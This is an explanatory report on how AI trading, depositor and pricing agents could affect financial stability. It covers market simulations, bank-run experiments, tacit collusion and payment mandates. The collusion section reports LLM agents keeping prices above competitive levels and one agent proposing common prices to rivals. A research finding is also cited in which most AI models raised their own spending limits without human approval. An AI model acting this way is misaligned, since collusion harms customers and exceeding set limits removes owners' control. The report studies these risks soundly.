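Other experiments let LLMs trade on public information such as dividends and past prices, with conflicting results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices in most LLM markets stayed near the asset's true value and rarely went through the booms and busts that human traders create. But the LLMs ended up with portfolios more alike than people's, which suggests they used similar strategies.

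Later work is less encouraging. *Machine Spirits* (2026) recreated a standard laboratory market with six traders and 50 periods, and some of its LLMs produced speculative bubbles much like those human traders produce. The paper suggests that earlier studies may have found calm markets because they tested too narrow a range of agents. The LLM traders in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) expected past price rises to continue, as many human investors do, and their trades followed their expectations unusually closely. This behavior can amplify price swings, because a rise leads to purchases that cause a further rise. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), auctions between LLM buyers and sellers settled on the expected market price less reliably than auctions between people.

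Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a more realistic market, with an order book that keeps unfilled orders from one round to the next. Eight agents, all running on GPT-4o, traded a share that paid an average dividend of $1.40 per round, while cash earned 5%. At that interest rate, a share that pays $1.40 per round forever is worth 1.40/0.05 = $28. The price rose towards $28 when trading started at $14, but when trading started at $56, the price was still far above $28 after 15 rounds.

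The failure to correct an inflated price may come from the choice of agents. Two of the eight were told to be optimistic about the share, two were market makers, and none were told to be pessimistic. A sample prompt in the paper also shows a price history that drops from $56 to $28 in one round, so the result may depend on the setup or even on the run.

Lopez-Lira's observations about instructions seem more likely to hold elsewhere. The same model could act as an investor who looks for bargains, a trader who follows trends or a market maker, depending on a few sentences in its prompt, and it kept to the assigned strategy even while losing money. So two firms that use the same model can trade quite differently, while firms with different models but similar prompts might trade alike and keep doing so after the strategy has stopped working.

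### From simulations to real markets

The simulations leave out several features of real markets, and the omissions don't all bias the results in the same direction. Ross and colleagues' market maker never withdraws, though many did in the 2010 crash, so their market may be calmer than a real one under stress. The simulated agents also mostly decide at the same time, while real agents' orders are more spread out because some act within seconds and others once a day. Wang and Saxena built a market of agents that trade as their tested LLMs did, and a single fake headline crashed it in every run with 400 agents. Each agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. A real brokerage's customers would probably be less synchronised.

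In real markets, a fund that keeps falling for false commentary loses money and then clients. The experiments keep the same agents throughout, however badly they do, which probably exaggerates how long a shared mistake would last. But competition could also make the surviving agents more alike, if they survive because they all use the best model and the same successful strategy. They would then make fewer everyday mistakes, but the market would be more exposed to any mistake they share.

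The results also depend on the choice of models. Hansen and Lee used four LLMs and Lopez-Lira used one. Firms will replace these models quickly, and nobody knows whether the next ones will behave the same way. Professional firms may not use LLMs to choose trades. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports that high-frequency traders and hedge funds that trade by formula tend to build their own models from statistical methods that predict prices, and mostly keep a person involved.

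### Would real agents stay apart?

There is a good case that agents would trade differently from one another. A pension fund that needs income in thirty years and a day trader who wants to sell by the afternoon should react differently to the same bad news, whatever model they use. Firms also pay for data that their rivals don't have. Each of these differences lowers r in the formula, and r can even be negative for agents with opposite strategies, such as one that buys after a fall and one that sells.

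Some evidence from a trading contest supports this view. Alpha Arena gave LLMs two weeks and $10,000 to trade US technology shares, and they lost about a third of the money. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Claude, make me rich*, the models "make wildly different decisions when given identical instructions". However, agents can disagree often and still be correlated enough to matter. If two agents each either buy or sell one share, and the correlation between their orders is 0.3, they take opposite sides 35% of the time. A hundred such agents would still produce the standard deviation of 55 calculated earlier, rather than the 10 expected if their orders were independent.

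Ross and colleagues divide the shared part of agents' behaviour into what comes from the model family and what comes from common circumstances. Mixing model families removes only the first part, so the agents' circumstances need to differ too. In the simulated market, the main common circumstance was that all the agents started with the same cash and holdings, so they hit their limits at about the same time. Real traders start with different portfolios, which would weaken this source of agreement outside the simulation. Different portfolios would do less to reduce agreement that comes from a common news feed.

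I therefore expect large institutions, which have their own data and long-standing differences in purpose, to behave less alike than small investors who use off-the-shelf agents. Wang and Saxena observe that builders tend to copy a few published designs that share models and news feeds, and that the most widely used academic design has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. A star means that a user bookmarked the code, not that they trade with it, but the count suggests where uniformity might appear first.

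### Correlated positions and fire sales

Agents that differ in calm markets may still have to sell together in a crisis. This was the FPC's main concern when it set out its view of AI trading in April 2025. It said that AI could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions, because they rely on a few models or data sets or because their own designs converge. In a shock, they might then all have to sell the same assets. It added that individual firms may not consider how their actions combine to affect the market.

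Borrowing turns similar positions into a fire sale, in which firms have to sell quickly at poor prices. Suppose a fund holds £100 of bonds, bought with £80 of borrowed money and £20 of its own, and its lenders won't let it hold more than five times its own money. If bonds fall by 5%, the holding is worth £95 and the fund's own money is down to £15. It may now hold only £75 of bonds, so it has to sell £20 worth, about a fifth of its holding. If many funds hold the same bonds, their sales push the price down again, which forces more sales. At this stage, the funds have to sell to stay within their lenders' limits, even if their models produce different forecasts.

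Even without debt, a falling price can act as the shared signal. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a crash on the scale of the one in 2010 lowered the price by 9.2%. Adding 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall increased the drop to 17.3%, without any false news or attacker.

The FPC also listed ways AI could make markets safer. Better use of data might help funds avoid being caught unprepared by a price move, and investment managers could offer more customised portfolios, which would make their holdings less alike. The risks it raised included models that learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, and models that collude. These were possibilities for the future, and the FPC said that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread.

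*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* notes that no experiment has yet tested whether the correlation between agents rises under stress. Lopez-Lira's agents, for example, could not borrow, so no fire sale could start in that market. A correlation measured on an ordinary day could therefore be badly misleading. If the correlation between agents' orders is 0.05 in calm markets and 0.5 in a crisis, the standard deviation of the total order flow from 100 agents rises from 24 to 71 times that of a single agent, even if no agent trades more heavily.

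## Could agents acting for depositors and lenders cause a bank run?

A bank promises its depositors their money whenever they ask, but lends most of it out for years. It can keep this promise as long as only a few people ask at a time. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw at once because each expects the others to, and this can make a bank fail even if its loans are sound. The classic account, *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, treats a run as a coordination problem, in which depositors do best if they all wait but nobody wants to wait while the others withdraw.

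### The arithmetic of a run

Suppose a bank owes its depositors £100 and holds £20 in cash and 80 loans. Each loan repays £1.10 if the bank holds it to the end, but fetches only £0.70 if the bank sells it today. If nobody withdraws, the bank ends up with 20 + 80 × 1.10 = £108, which pays everyone and leaves £8.

The first £20 of withdrawals comes out of cash and doesn't reduce the bank's spare £8. After that, the bank has to sell loans. To raise £1 it sells 1/0.70 = 1.43 loans, which would have repaid £1.57. It also owes £1 less, so each extra £1 withdrawn costs it £0.57. The spare £8 covers another 8/0.57 = £14 of withdrawals, so the bank can pay everyone if withdrawals total £34 or less.

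| Withdrawn now | Loans sold | Later value of remaining loans | Owed to those who wait | Paid per £1 owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 0 | £88 | £80 | £1.00 |
| £34 | 20 | £66 | £66 | £1.00 |
| £40 | 29 | £57 | £60 | £0.94 |
| £60 | 57 | £25 | £40 | £0.63 |
| £76 | 80 | £0 | £24 | £0.00 |

If withdrawals stay below £34, a depositor who waits loses nothing and avoids the trouble of moving the account. Above £34, those who wait share the loss. A depositor's best choice therefore depends on what they expect the others to do, and the expectation of a run, or of no run, can be self-fulfilling. Even a depositor who knows that every loan is sound should join a run if it looks large enough.

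### Scattered mistakes and a shared one

Now suppose the £100 belongs to 100 depositors with £1 each, and an AI agent manages each account. Each agent misreads the news on one day in ten and withdraws the money, then returns it the next morning. If the agents err independently, about 10 withdraw on a typical day, with a standard deviation of 3, and the bank pays them from cash. The chance that more than 34 err on the same day is less than one in ten billion.

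Suppose instead that 40 of the agents run on the same model and all misread the same story at the same time, still on one day in ten. Each agent is as reliable as before, but on the bad day they withdraw at least £40, and the depositors who wait can expect at most 94p in the pound. The other 60 agents may have read the story correctly, but once they see the withdrawals, they have good reason to withdraw too. If they do, the common-cause failure has set off a cascade that makes the false story about the bank true.

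### What LLM depositors did in a simulation

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tests how LLMs behave in this position. Its simulator, FRAIL, keeps the accounts and enforces the rules, while LLM agents make the decisions. The study used seven models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax M3. Each run used copies of a single model, and each model had five runs per condition.

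In the bank setting, 15 depositors hold 15 units of deposits for up to 12 rounds. A unit pays 1.00 if withdrawn and 1.114 if left to the end, provided the bank survives. The bank fails once withdrawals exceed 8.48 units, or 57% of deposits, so it is sturdier than the bank in the example above. It pays out at most 3.75 units per round. The agents can see the bank's cash, its assets and the previous round's withdrawals, but they can't communicate.

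The bank failed in 27 of the 35 runs (77%). It failed every time with Claude, GLM and both GPT models, and never with DeepSeek. The team repeated the test on four of the models with a richer bank, which survived only 3 of 20 runs.

In the debt-rollover setting, eight creditors have lent to one borrower, and their loans fall due in pairs in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A creditor whose loan is due can demand repayment or extend the loan for a round. The borrower has little cash, its first assets mature only in round 4, and it gets just 0.70 per unit for assets it sells early. It defaulted in 29 of 35 runs (83%), and 26 of these defaults came before round 4. Under the rules the creditors were given, repaying the first two creditors in round 1 already leaves the borrower just short of what it will owe the other six.

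In the crowdfunding setting, 15 backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14. Backers who don't pledge earn interest, and those who do get a refund if the project never starts. The project failed in only 8 of 35 trials (23%), probably because a backer who waits doesn't reduce the pledges already made, whereas a depositor who withdraws forces the bank to sell assets at a loss.

This also helps reconcile the results with those of Hansen and Lee, whose LLM traders rarely followed the crowd. In that experiment, other people's trades were only evidence about what an asset was worth. In FRAIL, other agents' withdrawals reduce what a depositor can get back, so leaving may be a reasonable choice. If the bank fails just past its breaking point, those who stayed recover about 0.84 per unit, while those who left get 1.00. In a one-time decision, staying is worthwhile only if the bank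 has at least a 59% chance of surviving.

### How much the failure rates mean

The 77% is not an estimate of how often real banks would fail, because the team deliberately set the parameters so that failure was possible but avoidable. The depositors had no insurance, and their instructions included a reminder that heavy withdrawals might indicate higher risk. The team tested each model only five times, so even a bank that failed every time might have a true survival rate as high as 43%. No people played the game, so the results can't show whether LLMs are more prone to bank runs than human depositors.

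The way the agents answered may also have started some of the runs. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing between 0 and 100 instead of choosing to stay or leave, and the simulator used that number to decide at random whether the agent left. Even low probabilities add up over repeated rounds. If all 15 agents answer 7 in every round, about 58% of them will have left after 12 rounds, which is enough to make the bank fail. An LLM could easily answer 5 or 10 to express slight unease without intending to withdraw within the year.

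This can't be the whole explanation, because the average answer climbed towards 53 as the runs went on. Still, a few early accidental exits would have given the other agents something to react to. Among possible further checks, Fu and colleagues list a version in which the agents choose directly, which would be well worth running.

### What kept the simulated banks alive

Fu and colleagues then tried three ways for participants to commit their money. With paid commitments, the bank offers a bonus to depositors who promise to stay. With unpaid agreements, it asks for the promise without a bonus, and signatories can leave after a round's notice. In a coalition, depositors organise themselves. Joining locks a member's money in, members can see the total, and leaving takes three rounds. The other two settings used similar arrangements, which produced these failure rates:

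| Setting | No commitments | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Offering depositors a bonus to stay worked less well than asking them to stay without one. A promised bonus adds to the bank's debts, so the bank offered bonuses sparingly. Depositors committed an average of 8.9 units under this arrangement, compared with 10.2 under unpaid agreements and 11.9 in coalitions.

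In the bank-run tests, coalitions and unpaid agreements differed by only one trial out of 35 in how often the bank survived. The results with coalitions varied sharply by model. The bank survived in only 1 of the 10 trials with the two GPT models, but in all 25 with the five models from other companies. Coalitions had a clearer advantage when the bank was weaker. In tests of four models with a poorer bank, the bank survived 15 of 20 trials with a coalition and 6 of 20 with unpaid agreements.

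Fu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to agents' greater confidence in staying once they see that others have committed. There is some support for this, since the average probability of withdrawing stayed near 20% among depositors who had not joined a coalition. But part of the effect is mechanical. The bank fails only if more than 8.48 of the 15 units leave, so once depositors have locked in 6.52 units, the others cannot make it fail, whatever they believe. Coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone. This is close to a voluntary freeze on a large part of the deposits.

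Real depositors may be less willing to consent. An agent would need its owner's permission to lock up the money just when the bank looks shaky, and the owner would be even better off if other people locked up theirs while the owner kept access.

### Withdrawals without panic

In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the possibility that AI agents could cause bank runs. He was speaking for himself rather than for the Federal Reserve. *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026) says it was his fourth speech in a year to deal entirely with AI. Barr argued that customers have so far had to order each transfer themselves, whereas an agent could notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or a sign of trouble at the bank, and move the money at once. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de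 IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports that if many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in.

Barr said that even legitimate agents working for retail customers could speed up a bank run, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. The Bank of England's FPC warned later that month that increasingly autonomous AI could add to liquidity pressures as its use spreads across payments, trading and investment, Business Quarter reports. Fast-moving deposits would be one source of that pressure, even if every agent did what its owner wanted.

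Barr's two triggers are a better rate and a sign of trouble, and a better rate can move deposits even when nobody doubts the bank. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* describes a bank that loses its deposits without any customer panicking, because software finds higher interest at a competitor and transfers the money. The speed of the outflow can then give people good reason to doubt the bank.

In the first example, whether the bank can pay everyone in full depends on how quickly depositors withdraw the £40. If they withdraw it in an afternoon, the bank has to sell loans at £0.70 and can no longer pay everyone in full. Suppose they withdraw it over several months instead, and the bank has time to find buyers who pay £0.95. Each £1 it raises from loans then costs it about £0.16 instead of £0.57, and it can survive withdrawals of up to about £70.

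The case that agents would also make panic more likely is weaker. Agents that share a model may all believe the same false rumour, as in the example with 40 mistaken withdrawals. But an agent might also check a rumour against the bank's accounts before acting, or notice that insurance covers its owner's balance, which a frightened person could overlook. Faster transfers would make either kind of run more dangerous once it had begun, but we can't infer from them how often runs would begin.

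### How fast people already run

Depositors can cause a bank run without AI agents, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Fu and colleagues recount that depositors asked for more than $40 billion in a single day. That was about a quarter of the bank's deposits. Mobile banking and social media sped up the withdrawals, according to BTC-ECHO. Regulators closed the bank the next day, and by the end of the weekend the US government had guaranteed all its deposits.

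Withdrawals of $40 billion over ten hours average around $4 billion an hour. Agents could probably withdraw money faster, but most of the benefit of slower withdrawals had already been lost. A bank can't sell a large book of loans at a good price in one day, so a ten-minute run is little worse for loan sales than a ten-hour one. The difference matters more for emergency lending, because a central bank can lend against a bank's assets the same day if the two have prepared for it, but would struggle to do so in ten minutes.

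Silicon Valley Bank was also unusual in that its customers were mainly technology companies and their investors, many of whom knew one another, and more than nine-tenths of its deposits were uninsured. Company treasurers with balances far above the insured limit, whose agents watch the same news, might be a closer parallel to those customers than the retail customers in Barr's warning.

### What stands in the way

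In the US, deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so a customer with $20,000 gets the money back even if the bank fails. An agent that knows this has little reason to join a run. Agents might even make the system safer by splitting large balances among several banks to keep them insured. But insurance doesn't stop agents from chasing higher interest rates, and it may encourage them to, because an insured customer's money is just as safe if the bank paying the highest rate is in trouble.

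Limits on transfers slow withdrawals but don't change anyone's wish to withdraw. The FRAIL bank limited transfers to a quarter of all deposits per round but still failed in 77% of baseline runs. The delay didn't help because no central bank lent money and the price of the bank's assets was no better in the next round. A real limit is more useful if it gives officials or lenders time to act.

A limit would be much harder for an agent to get around if the bank enforced it and the agent couldn't change it. According to BTC-ECHO, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on digital wallets from the payments company Circle without human approval.

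Banks can also prepare by holding more cash. With £30 in cash and 70 loans, the bank in the example could survive withdrawals of up to about £42 instead of £34, so the shared mistake by 40 agents would no longer make it fail. Its profit in good times would fall from £8 to £7. *US Fed's expected bank-liquidity plan risks harming financial stability, Barr says* (Roland, 2026) reports that in June Barr criticised an expected proposal to relax the Federal Reserve's liquidity requirements. If agents do make deposits more mobile, the case for keeping those requirements becomes stronger.

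For now, inertia is probably the main protection. Many people leave savings in accounts that pay almost nothing because switching is a nuisance, and a capable agent would remove much of that nuisance. Few agents can do this yet. Most people who use AI for their finances ask it for explanations or suggestions, and banks can't always verify the agents that try to act in customers' accounts. Barr also raised this problem, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Payments by agents are more common in cryptocurrency. BTC-ECHO reports that AI systems have started more than 138 million transactions through the x402 protocol, but most were tiny payments for computing power or access to AI models.

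That could change quickly. Applications to test AI products with the FCA have risen by roughly half in a year and include several pilots of payments by agents, according to Legal 500. To judge the danger to a particular bank, we would need to know what share of its deposits, by value, agents can move. If agents controlled 5% of deposits at the bank in the example and all withdrew together, they would take £5 of its £20 in cash. They would need to control more than 34% to break it on their own. But if frightened customers had already withdrawn £25, agents controlling another 10% could break it.

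## Can AI agents raise prices together without being told to?

In tacit collusion, competing firms keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to, because each takes into account how the others would respond to a price cut. Sellers' AI agents can each earn more this way, as long as the others also hold back from cutting prices. This differs from correlated trading, in which agents only react alike to the same news.

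### How a high price can last

Most of the experiments use the same simulated market, in which two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

100 × x₁ / (1 + x₁ + x₂) units, where x = e^((2 − p)/0.25).

In the competitive outcome, each firm maximises its profit for the current period, given the other's price, and each charges about $1.47 and earns 22.3 per period. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.92 and earn 33.75 from each.

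Suppose both firms charge $1.92. The first could cut its price to $1.66 and earn about 41, while the second firm's profit would fall to 20. The cut would be profitable if the firms competed only once. But when they compete repeatedly, the second firm sees the cut and can drop its price to $1.47 in the next period. The first firm gains about 7.4 once, then loses 11.5 in every period the punishment lasts. When the second firm returns to $1.92, the first has good reason to follow. A firm that foresees this never makes the cut, so an outsider may see only two steady, high prices.

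If the punishment would last forever, the high price holds as long as both firms value next period's profit at no less than a certain fraction of this period's:

(profit from cutting − profit at the high price) / (profit from cutting − competitive profit) = (41.2 − 33.75) / (41.2 − 22.3) = 0.39.

The punishment works only if the rival notices the price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the chance of detection to the formula. If the rival notices one cut in ten, the required fraction rises to 0.87.

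Researchers often measure the outcome with the profit-gain index:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. If each firm in this market earns 28, the index is (28 − 22.3) / (33.75 − 22.3), or about 0.5.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) started the current debate. The pricing programs in the study used Q-learning, a method that tries out prices and records in a table how profitable each one has been in each situation. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had designed them to cooperate. Their profit-gain index was typically between 0.7 and 0.9 by the end. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices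 over several periods.

One objection is that training takes far too long. Under the usual test, it is complete only when a program's preferred prices have stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row, which would be 274 years at one price a day. A firm could train its program in a simulator, but the real market might behave differently.

The result also depends on the learning method. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven other methods in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of the 21 pairings that didn't include a method called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price, but two copies of UCB stayed close to the highest price allowed.

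Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) applied Q-learning to securities trading in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated speculators have private information about an asset's value. Heavy trading on this information moves the price and reveals the information, so the speculators earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously. The programs learned to do so, and their profits stayed above the competitive level.

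The programs reached this outcome in two ways. In the first, each program treated an unusual price as a sign that another speculator had traded too heavily, and responded by trading aggressively itself. This is the punishment mechanism described earlier, and it works only if random trading doesn't hide the signal.

The second route is a shared learning bias, which requires no threat. An aggressive strategy sometimes loses a lot through bad luck, and the program then stops trying it and never learns that it is profitable on average. If all the programs share this bias, they all trade too cautiously and profit from it. Other investors lose more to them, and prices reflect less information about what assets are worth.

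### What LLM pricing agents do

The objection about time does not apply to LLMs, because they need no training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each agent received both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a machine. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation.

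The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first ended by repeating that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second included the point that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions. Profits came close to the monopoly level under the first and averaged 28.6, or an index of 0.55, under the second.

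The agents rarely mentioned price wars in their notes, and when they did, it was nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether the notes affected prices, the team rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The agent's next price rose by about $0.04 on average. A note about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

There is less evidence that the agents punished each other effectively. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, agents with the first version of the instructions charged only about 1 cent less in the next period. If they always responded this weakly, a firm could undercut permanently at $1.66 and earn about 39 per period, instead of 33.75. This 1-cent average may hide stronger reactions to large cuts. But when the two firms used different versions, the agent with the undercutting version earned more. The high prices seem to last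 partly because neither agent tries undercutting for long enough to find that it is more profitable, much like the second route in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's market.

The wording of the instructions also affected agents' profits in auctions. Agents kept 11.5% of the item's value as profit when their instructions stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, but only 0.6% when the instructions stressed that higher bids win more often.

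### Newer models and less similar sellers

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. The average profit was 27.19, an index of 0.43. The effect persists in this much more capable model but is well below GPT-4's near-monopoly result.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran the original design with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second wording, the average price was below the competitive level. Wording therefore affected prices in this model too, but the finding that both versions raise prices did not replicate.

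Using identical agents is another weak point, because real competitors differ. Fish and colleagues reply that prices stayed above the competitive level when the two firms used different instructions. Keppo and colleagues tested larger differences, using a version of DeepSeek-R1 and, in fewer runs, GPT-5-mini. They told "patient" agents to value future profits and "short-sighted" agents to consider only the current period. The table gives the study's average prices and the profit-gain index that the demand formula implies if both sellers charge the average price.

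| Pair of agents | DeepSeek price | DeepSeek index | GPT-5-mini price | GPT-5-mini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 0.91 | $2.31 | 0.14 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 0.49 | $2.00 | 0.96 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 0.36 | $2.09 | 0.83 |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | 0.00 | $1.05 | −1.7 |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile. The DeepSeek results support this, but the GPT-5-mini results fit less easily. Two patient agents charged customers 57% more than the competitive price, which was so far above what a monopolist would charge that the agents gained little. Mixed pairs charged less and earned nearly as much as a monopolist, so differences between agents left customers slightly better off and sellers much better off.

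Explicitly telling two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion lowered their price to $1.04, barely above cost. Customers would benefit, but few merchants would keep an agent that gave up almost all their profit.

Adding competitors also brings prices closer to the competitive level, though perhaps not as close as the study suggests. Three DeepSeek agents charged $2.00, the price a monopolist owning all three firms would charge. Four agents charged $1.63, and five charged $1.51. The study reports that last price as only 3% above the competitive price, but it uses the competitive price for two sellers. Under the same demand formula, five competing sellers would charge about $1.31, so the agents' price was still about 15% above the competitive price.

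Pairing an LLM with a Q-learning program kept prices within 2–8% of the competitive level. Pairing a larger version of DeepSeek with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Using different models may therefore protect customers less than using different kinds of program.

The information agents receive may matter even more. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, LLMs that saw a full history of their rival's prices kept prices high even when the cheapest seller got every customer. Those given periodic summaries of their own results moved close to the competitive price. Tests that changed one feature at a time suggested that hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects. This fits the theory, since a firm can't punish a price cut it doesn't see.

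A competitor can also exploit an LLM that keeps its price high. In one test by the same team, a simple learning program kept its price just below the LLM's and took 71% of the two firms' combined profit. The LLM lowered its price after about 200 periods.

### Evidence from real markets

Keppo and colleagues say that LLM pricing is too recent for large public datasets to exist. The closest evidence they cite is a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which covers older pricing software. Margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. We would expect this if the programs were keeping one another's prices up, rather than just helping each station to price better.

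Fish and colleagues report that some firms, including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, already use generative AI for pricing. The simulated markets most resemble financial markets with few sellers and public prices, such as mortgages in a small country. They are a poor guide to a busy stock exchange, where thousands of anonymous traders can undercut one another.

LLM agents can also collude by dividing markets between them, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when choosing how much of several goods to sell. If agents can send messages, they can collude explicitly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes an Andon Labs test in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to rival agents, and later noted that the coordination had worked.

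### Why the law fits poorly

Competition law in most countries prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices. Two petrol stations that only watch and match each other's prices generally break no law. Prosecutors therefore look for a meeting, a message or a shared plan, and most of these experiments involve none of these.

A firm may not know what its agent is doing. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that this could make such cases very hard to prosecute. A careful merchant might ask the model, but when the team asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not.

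The vending test does include something that looks like an offer to fix prices. But if the owner neither asked for the message nor knew about it, it is unclear whose intention it expressed. One response is to make firms responsible for understanding their own software. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department took this position in May 2026, saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

Another option is to judge firms by their prices, whatever their intentions. Researchers can do this in simulations because they wrote the demand formula and know the competitive price. An authority would have to estimate that price, and a firm could respond that it charged more because its costs had risen or its product was better.

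Rules about what agents can see may be easier to enforce. The US government's case against RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, targeted information sharing between competitors, and Keppo and colleagues say their results support the reasoning behind it. But such rules can't hide prices that shops have to show their customers. An authority could also test a firm's agent in a simulated market by cutting a rival's price and watching how the agent responds. Bichler and colleagues point out that checking the model and its instructions would not be enough, because the same model can behave very differently with different data.

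Garra compared several remedies in simulation. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a new competitor lowered them further.

Market-abuse law is also hard to apply here. In a US spoofing case such as Sarao's, the government must show that the trader meant to cancel the orders. UK and EU rules rely less on intent because they also cover trading that holds a price at an artificial level. But the programs in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's market profit by trading too little. A regulator would have to argue that they should have traded more, and there is no general duty to trade.

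### Could a model learn to profit from a crisis?

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has also raised a concern that goes further than collusion. In an April 2025 paper, it warned that trading models might learn to profit from market stress, and so help to cause it, without their managers intending this or being aware of it.

The paper cites no experiment for this concern, and none of the experiments described here tests it. The research on collusion supports only one part of it, that programs can settle on profitable behaviour nobody specified. Wang and Saxena's simulated agents deepened a crash because they sold as prices fell, not because they had learned that crashes are profitable.

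A program that learns by trial and error in a real market would probably struggle to learn to push the market towards a crash for profit, because crises are rare, whereas a high price pays off in every period. A firm that trains its program in a simulator could expose it to thousands of crashes overnight. An LLM might not need the practice, since its training text includes many accounts of traders who made fortunes from crises. A direct test would need agents that can bet on falling prices and trade enough to move them. Researchers could then check whether these agents push a fragile market towards a crash more often than similar agents that can't profit from one.

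## What can go wrong when agents buy, sell and pay for people and firms?

Sellers' agents can cost customers money by keeping prices high across a whole market. A customer can also lose money on a single purchase if their own agent misinterprets the request, chooses or bargains badly, or acts on false information. In the earlier running shoes example, where a customer wants a pair for under £100 and the merchant's agent quotes £92, someone has to rely on another party's system at every step.

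| Step | What happens | Who relies on whom |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The customer describes the shoes | The customer relies on the agent to understand |
| Search | The agent looks for shops | The agent relies on rankings and on pages that merchants wrote |
| Offer | The merchant's agent quotes £92 | The shopping agent relies on the merchant's description |
| Mandate | The customer authorises the purchase | The merchant and the bank rely on the approval screen |
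| Authentication | The agent identifies itself | The merchant relies on whoever vouches for the agent |
| Payment | The bank releases the money | The bank relies on the mandate, and the merchant on the bank |
| Dispute | The customer complains | Everyone relies on the stored records |

Digital signatures can protect a purchase from the mandate onwards. The earlier steps (the instruction, the search and the offer) are mostly in ordinary language, and the customer depends on the agent's judgement for them.

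### How a mandate works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is built on mandates, which are recorded, checkable statements of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard, PayPal and Revolut, backed the protocol's launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, came out in April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained*.

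AP2 relies on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to sign a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

If the customer is present, the merchant signs a checkout that lists the shoes and the £92 price. The shopping agent passes the checkout to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the customer the purchase and asks for approval. AP2 doesn't allow an LLM to run this screen. The customer's approval produces two signed mandates. One shows the merchant that the agent may buy these shoes, and the other shows the customer's bank or wallet provider that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a short code computed from the merchant's checkout, so the code no longer matches if someone changes the price to £95.

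The customer can also approve a purchase in advance by signing an "open" mandate, which contains the agent's public key and limits such as running shoes for at most £100 by Friday. When the agent finds a pair, it signs the final mandates itself, and the merchant and the bank, rather than the agent's owner, check the purchase against the limits. AP2 requires fixed code for these checks, so they are execution boundaries.

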